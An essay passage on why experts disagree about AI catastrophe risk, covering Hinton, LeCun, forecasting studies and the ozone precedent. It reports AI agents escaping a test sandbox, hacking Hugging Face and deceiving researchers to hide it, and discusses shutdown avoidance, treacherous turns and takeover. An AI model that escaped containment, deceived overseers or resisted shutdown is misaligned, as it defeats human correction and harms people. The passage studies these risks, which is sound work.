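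Narayanan and Kapoor reply that after a capable model is built, companies still have to turn it into products, and people and organizations have to rearrange their work around those products, which took decades with electricity. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. He and Kapoor also reject scenarios in which AI improves itself explosively. In a passage quoted by the legal review site Jotwell, they argue that people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They therefore see no need to plan for superintelligence yet.

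The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, replies point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejecting both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the claim that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. In the scenario, as dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the United States and China set up special economic zones to get around the usual obstacles. The group could also argue more simply that an AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt its model, because it can use the model in its own research as soon as it works. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the economic effects more than it would delay the next model.

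LeCun's doubts are narrower than people often assume. He accepts that very capable machines are possible, but he has long argued that language models, today's leading method, lack an understanding of the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings behave (see Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

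#### Goals

Hinton's argument for this step doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he imagined an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way is to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton also worries about the subgoals a system might adopt. It can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so nearly any task gives it a reason to prevent that, and taking control from people is often a good way to get things done. Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

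Theorists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Growiec and Prettner emphasize that it requires only that the system's objectives conflict with ours, for example over the use of electricity, and not that the system be conscious or hostile.

Mitchell answered this kind of story in *The New York Times* in 2019. She thought it incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but unable to grasp what its instructions meant, because she expected intelligence on that level to bring common sense with it. Hinton's example is now consistent with part of her argument, since his really smart AI does understand what people meant. Mitchell's objection gives reason to expect fewer crude misunderstandings as systems improve. It doesn't show that a system will care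 what people want, because a system could understand an intention without sharing it, as a con artist does with his victims.

LeCun objects that a wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Some social animals evolved that wish, but engineers needn't build it into machines. He applies the same reasoning to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them.

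Hinton describes the same agents in almost the same terms. He told his interviewer that the main concern of today's systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". LeCun finds this reassuring because a machine that does what people ask needs only better instructions and containment, while Hinton sees it as the problem because nobody can list in advance every harmful way of reaching a goal. Hinton's view gets some support from his report that the agents also deceived the researchers to hide what they had done, although the task, as he describes it, was to exploit a software flaw. If the deception was the agents' own idea, "exactly what they've been asked to do" is an incomplete description. It still doesn't show that they had lasting goals of their own, as opposed to a strong drive to complete one task.

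#### Correction

Growiec and Prettner argue that engineers' usual way of making things safe, watching them fail, won't work for a system powerful enough to take control, because nobody could correct it afterwards. The method of aligning it with human interests would therefore have to work the first time it matters. They also write that there is a consensus that the common method of training models on human feedback will not scale to such systems. But they cite only two authors for this, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Evan Hubinger, both on the worried side, and a shared view within one camp is much weaker than a consensus.

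*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems well behaved during training and shows different priorities only after its owners deploy it with enough capability. If that can happen, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a dangerous system of this kind would pass too.

The most practical reply is that people can control systems without fully understanding them. A bank doesn't know what its clerks secretly want, so it limits how much money each can move, requires two signatures for large transfers and audits the books. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar safeguards around AI, borrowed largely from computer security, and hold that these can reduce the risk enough even if alignment fails. The AI Futures Project rejects this claim. The bank comparison gets weaker as the clerks become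 smarter than the auditors, so much of the disagreement depends on how far AI surpasses human abilities. If systems stay roughly within human reach, ordinary security can probably reduce the risk a great deal.

LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right, but this supports his position less than it seems to. Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed new break-ins in September, some of them after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If the labs could have prevented the incidents and twice didn't, then people failed to correct the problem for ordinary reasons. His comment supports the view that correction is possible, but estimating the risk also requires knowing how likely correction is.

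#### Containment

If a dangerous system exists and its makers haven't corrected it, the worried side expects competition to weaken everyone else's defenses. Growiec and Prettner argue that firms will hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and that firms that prefer to keep a person in charge will lose out to those that don't. They think such a takeover would be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than ours. Hinton makes the same point: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

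Ng answered in 2023 that humanity has long experience of steering things more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states. This is a good argument against the idea that anything smarter than us must rule us, but it is less reassuring about speed, because people took centuries to build the institutions that restrain states and companies, and had many disasters on the way. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their hope in this step. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it access, and want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure.

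Hinton doesn't treat failure as certain either. On *Newsnight* he said that governments will end up cooperating because they share an interest in preventing AI from replacing people, but he is unsure whether they'll do so in time. He wants governments to have independent evaluators test models, and in October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists who called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. They would have had little reason to sign if they were sure that containment would fail.

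### Multiplying the steps

Suppose one person thinks each step is fairly likely and another thinks each is fairly unlikely. Each number below is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Worried | Doubtful | Ratio | Well-known doubters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | Narayanan and Kapoor; LeCun, about language models |
| Goals | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | LeCun, Mitchell |
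| Correction | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Containment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | Narayanan and Kapoor, Ng |
| All four | 0.189 | 0.0016 | 118 | |

The numbers are invented, and none of the people in the last column has endorsed them. The worried person's total is about 19% and the doubtful person's is 0.16%. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 118. Two reasonable people can therefore reach very different conclusions without disagreeing much on any single question.

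Assigning each step a probability between 56% and 67% gives Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, so he needs to think each step only a little more likely than not. Reaching Yampolskiy's 99% the same way requires an average of about 99.7% per step, which leaves almost no chance that luck, good engineering or a timely law will prevent a catastrophe. An estimate of effectively zero also requires near-certainty, but only that one step won't happen. The two extreme estimates therefore need much stronger evidence than those in between.

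Most of the method's weaknesses push the result down. People tend to forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. Somebody might think that institutions contain nine in ten dangerous technologies and so put the chance that containment fails at 0.1. But by that step, a system more capable than people has gone wrong and its makers have failed to notice or fix it, and institutions probably do worse than usual in those circumstances. Splitting a story into more steps also makes it look less likely, because every added factor below one shrinks the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI catastrophe, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

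The bigger problem is that a chain describes only one route to catastrophe. A catastrophe could also come from deliberate misuse, an accident, or a gradual handover of decisions in which no system behaves badly. Growiec and Prettner say the total risk must be greater than their analysis shows, because they consider only takeover. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes.

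Suppose there are three other routes to catastrophe, and both people give each one an independent 1% chance. The worried person's total rises from 19% to 21%, while the doubtful person's rises from 0.16% to 3.1%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 118 to about 7. A very low estimate of catastrophe therefore requires a low estimate for every route, but most of the public debate is about only one.

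Even a 0.16% chance of catastrophe might matter to a government. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay to reduce the risk, and conclude that even low probabilities of catastrophe justify substantial spending on safety research. Their conclusion depends on how they value the loss of all future people's welfare, but it means that someone can agree with the scientists who doubt the risk and still want more done to reduce it.

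### Which step events have narrowed

Two reports from November 2026 are mainly about capability. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR reported that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

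The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" moves its forecasts much earlier. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

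METR measured what models can do, though mostly on software tasks, many with answers that a computer can check. The AI Futures forecasts are judgments by people who were already among the most worried, and they rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every one of METR's measurements and still say that they show only that models have improved, not that the economy has been transformed. It is harder to accept the measurements and still believe that AI will stay well below human ability for a generation.

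If the evidence persuaded both people in the table to put capability at 0.95, the worried person's total would rise from 19% to 20% and the doubtful person's from 0.16% to 0.38%. They would then agree on the step with the best evidence, but their totals would still differ by a factor of more than 50. Better benchmarks alone can't close the gap, because most of it comes from the other three steps.

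Capability affects the other steps indirectly, since fast progress leaves less time for finding faults and passing laws. If the doubtful person also raised correction from 0.2 to 0.3 and containment from 0.1 to 0.2 for that reason, the total would be about 1.1%, seven times the original figure. That adjustment depends on a judgment about laboratories and governments, which METR's tests don't measure. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant to goals and correction, but Hinton and LeCun both cite it to support views they already held.

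### The exchange of September 2026

The argument reached a much larger public on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that the companies were gambling with people's lives (Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Within days, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, said that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said that it might already be too late to avoid humanity's eradication.

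Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what his colleagues believe, which he was well placed to know, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, drew this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of the thinking inside the laboratories, but called some of his claims speculative and told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Someone who expects a catastrophe in the 2040s could side with Marcus against Coxon on that date and still be very worried.

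Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejected the warnings. On September 18 he told CBS that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible, according to China's *Global Times* (陈, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, 2026). He had already called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in July (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

Three days later, at an event during the UN General Assembly, a journalist asked members of the UN's scientific panel about these warnings. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the panel, answered that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that hardly matters, when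 the truth is more complicated. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports both answers, and Bengio's remark that the problem with shouting loudly is that others can do it too.

Barral and Ressa objected to the way people were talking about the risk, but neither claimed that it was small. Their remarks don't reject Coxon's warning as false, though a reader who saw only the headline about UN experts and "apocalyptic" rhetoric might conclude that the panel had done so. Hinton, who wants independent tests, could easily accept Barral's advice to study the question.

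Huang then criticized Hinton by name in a *New York Times* podcast published on September 23. He said that Hinton's 10% was not based on science, that a claim doesn't become science because a scientist makes it, and that such predictions do harm (NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026)). The first two points are fair, and two weeks earlier Hinton had said something close to the first when he told the BBC that nobody knows how to make the estimate. But if no scientific method produces 10%, none produces Huang's 0% either, and 0% is the stronger claim because it rules out the possibility completely.

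Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if people told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows why a 10% risk would be intolerable, but it doesn't address Huang's complaint that the 10% figure itself was unsupported.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and blamed effective altruism. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train AI, Barral works for a company that builds it, and LeCun's firm is betting on a rival method. Hinton left Google in 2023, partly to speak without such ties. Such interests are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't show which of the four steps is wrong.

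Huang's sharpest criticism was that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or so, and hospitals still need them. But he also points out that AI agents have now gone rogue and communicated among themselves, which skeptics not long ago considered far-fetched. His mixed record is a reason to treat his 10% estimate as very rough, but it doesn't support an estimate of zero.

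## Whether discussion and new evidence bring experts closer

Hinton and LeCun each saw the same attack on Hugging Face as support for what he already believed. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions must have equal estimates once they all know each other's estimates and know that everyone is rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper that discusses the theorem, calls the assumption of identical starting points problematic.

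Different starting estimates can keep people apart even when they agree about what the evidence means. Suppose a worried researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%. Both accept that a new finding is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the worried researcher moves to 71% and the skeptic to 1%, which widens the gap between them from 20 points to 70. The skeptic would go above 90% only if the finding were about 9,000 times as likely.

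There are four main explanations for why experts' estimates stay apart, and each predicts something different about what happens when they talk:

- One side knows less than the other. Explaining the arguments should then close much of the gap.
- They have different assumptions about how the world usually changes. Talking should then achieve little, and it would take a lot of evidence to bring them together.
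- They have different standards of evidence, for example about how far to trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning. A demonstration might then persuade people whom no argument could.
- They have different values or interests. Neither arguments nor evidence would then help much, though the two sides might still bargain over policy.

### Whether skeptics simply don't know the arguments

Field tested the first explanation in the 2025 survey on why experts disagree. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 (10%) responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical terms.

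The beliefs fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

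Field's results don't show that experts divide neatly into two camps. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. When experts rated the statement that future AIs will be tools on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

Field also found that the people least familiar with safety research were the least concerned, and suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts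 for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

The paper's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The figure given there is 21%, but that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. In one of the paper's tables, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

The link also doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes skepticism, because people who are worried about AI will read about it and learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers know the terms because of their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, but their average answers probably come from only seven, since each is a whole number of sevenths (1.57, 3.71 and 4.71, for example). Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship program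 that funded the survey.

The survey also included a small experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

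People at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard about an hour of discussion. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. These attendees' mean estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points, to 56.9%.

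Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well had given similar estimates to those who didn't, which doesn't fit Field's pattern.

The speaker measured the effect of his own talk on an audience that had chosen to hear it. A persuasive skeptic might have convinced the same newcomers of the opposite view. So the study shows that people who have heard little about AI risk are easy to persuade, but not that the talk brought their views closer to the truth. Explaining why well-informed people disagree requires studies of people who already know the arguments.

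### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, along with 80 superforecasters. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons.

The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. For dates as distant as 2100, it couldn't wait to see who was right, so it asked people to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that a person who understands what others think is probably also a better judge of the question.

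The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. (The tournament asked for percentages, and asking for odds might have lowered all of these numbers.)

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated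 how worried others were.

The second finding reflects a common human error, but the first is ambiguous. Someone who honestly believes AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary, and so would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

Forecasters who scored higher on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other people's views, also gave lower estimates of risk. That would favor the skeptics if reciprocal scoring measures good judgment. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

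The tournament was also an imperfect test of persuasion. Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained that discussion in the tournament's comment threads was slow, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

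Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

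### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarizes the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

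Eleven participants were "concerned" about AI and eleven were "skeptics". The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

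A concerned group and a skeptical group forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

Little of the disagreement seems to come from ignorance. The institute reports that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, though a commenter noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics also expected powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%.

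The groups disagreed about what happens after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics therefore expect people to stay in charge for centuries after machines outperform them at most economically relevant mental work. The institute says the groups disagree about how soon AI will far surpass people in everything, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Three of these match steps in the four-step case for catastrophe. The other, the difficulty of killing everyone, matters only if "catastrophe" means extinction or collapse.

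The groups almost agreed when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group's median estimate was a 40% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the skeptics' was 30%. Many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% for the shorter period does not mean that they see AI as harmless.

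The institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to different views of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both precedents are real, and no fact about AI shows which one applies.

The groups also disagreed about how much to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the summary suggested that this came from the positions themselves rather than from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while skeptics can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the one about AI is wrong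 too. This reply would be stronger if those people also had good records in forecasting AI.

Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their opponents, reports that about 34% described a change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each theory holds. That kind of partial agreement is harder to reach about AI catastrophe, because researchers can't run the decisive experiment.

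### How much of the disagreement is about values

Evidence would not resolve the disagreement if it were mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for value conflicts in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many AI researchers since 2018. Three language models split the guests' arguments into premises and labeled each one as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find contradictions between them.

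In nearly 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

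The study can't exclude a hidden conflict of values, because speakers left more than 40% of their value judgments unstated and the models had to infer them. It also can't measure the influence of interests, because podcast speakers don't cite selling chips or a career spent warning about AI as reasons for their views. But the concerned and skeptical groups had eight weeks to bring up conflicts of values, and the institute also found that they differed mainly about what will happen.

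Koçak and colleagues hope that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. Some can be narrowed this way, but the claim that a system far smarter than people would escape human control is hard to test before anyone has built one. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements now mostly about forecasts and causes may turn into conflicts of identity, which evidence would do much less to resolve.

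### Whether better forecasters worry more or less

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the worried or the skeptical participants had forecast better. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts answering questions in their own field. Individually, neither group did better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

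Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four AI results were scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, experts had given these results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Both groups thought the Olympiad result was the least likely, with experts giving it 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

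The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected, so the combined ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1. This evidence also concerns only how fast AI is improving, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe.

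The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Specialists in both AI and climate technology had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which fits the idea that specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field. The superforecasters assumed that the world changes slowly, which made their forecasts more accurate than the specialists' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

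Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Most of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy had little to do with AI. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the tournament report's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 short-run indicators between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI. If both groups make roughly the same predictions for 2025, even the results of questions about AI can't show which group is right about 2100.

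The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

### Whether the two groups have moved closer since

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly survey of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which began in June 2025. The experts disagreed widely in the first surveys. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. Computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average, which suggests that differences in professional knowledge explain little of the disagreement.

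In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how much AI will affect society by 2040, repeating a question from nine months earlier. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 264 people who responded both times, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half. Most individuals moved little, with 74% staying within one point of their first answer, but one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity.

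Superforecasters now expect some AI milestones sooner than experts do. On METR's test of how long a software task AI can complete, the median superforecaster expected models to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did. The people and questions were different, but it looks as though three years of visible progress changed superforecasters' expectations after four months of argument had failed to.

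That agreement extends to moderate harms. In May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert's estimate was 62%, and the median superforecaster's was 70% (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026)). Most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The older disagreement was about far larger disasters, on the scale of 800 million deaths.

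The experts' estimates for that larger disaster, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some of the spread in unconditional estimates of risk may therefore be disagreement about AI progress over the next few years, a disagreement that events will settle.

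### What each side says would change its mind

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the concerned and skeptical groups to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics who were unpersuaded by theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would raise their estimates of the risk. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without the danger they expected.

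Otherwise, the groups were waiting for different news. The skeptics' best cruxes were about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment and alignment research, so evidence that researchers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend would reassure them. Answering one group's questions would often leave the other unmoved. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which fill much of the public debate, turned out to be weak cruxes for both. (The 2026 panel's fivefold difference depends on a much larger change, AI that matches the best humans at nearly everything.)

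Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if those peers have studied the evidence, but it can also keep a group's views from changing, because each member waits for the others to change first.

The institute calculated that even learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. It points out that the small effect is partly a matter of logic, because if both sides could foresee a question that was likely to end the disagreement, they would already disagree less.

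The 5% also understates how far a skeptic might move, because it is measured in percentage points. If the skeptics' median rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, that would close only about 5% of the distance to the concerned group's 20%. The two groups would look almost as far apart as before, but a government would probably care a good deal about a tenfold increase in the risk.

The attack on Hugging Face resembles the kind of demonstration that skeptics asked for, but their crux was about systems that replicate themselves and resist shutdown, and the attack didn't persuade LeCun. A crux can help resolve a disagreement only if people agree beforehand on which observations would count. Scientists who argue in public rarely do this, but the institute's participants had to, because they wrote their cruxes as forecasting questions with fixed dates.

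## How scientists came to agree on ozone loss and global warming

In 1987, atmospheric scientists who disagreed about the ozone layer sent up a research plane, knowing which results would support each side. They had been arguing since 1974, and for most of that time ozone loss was a future risk that nobody had observed, as AI catastrophe is now. Global warming took much longer to settle because scientists had to separate human influence from natural variation in the climate.

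### A danger that nobody had observed

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy some of this layer.

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing near the ground removes them, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

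- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the chlorine comes free and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Because the gases rise slowly, any damage would keep growing for some time after factories stopped making them. Governments faced the evidence dilemma, since waiting for visible damage meant accepting further damage.

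Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly changed their estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept using CFCs. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported estimates of 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979. The Academy's 1982 panel lowered the estimate to between 5% and 9%, and by 1984 the widely accepted figure was only 2% to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986).

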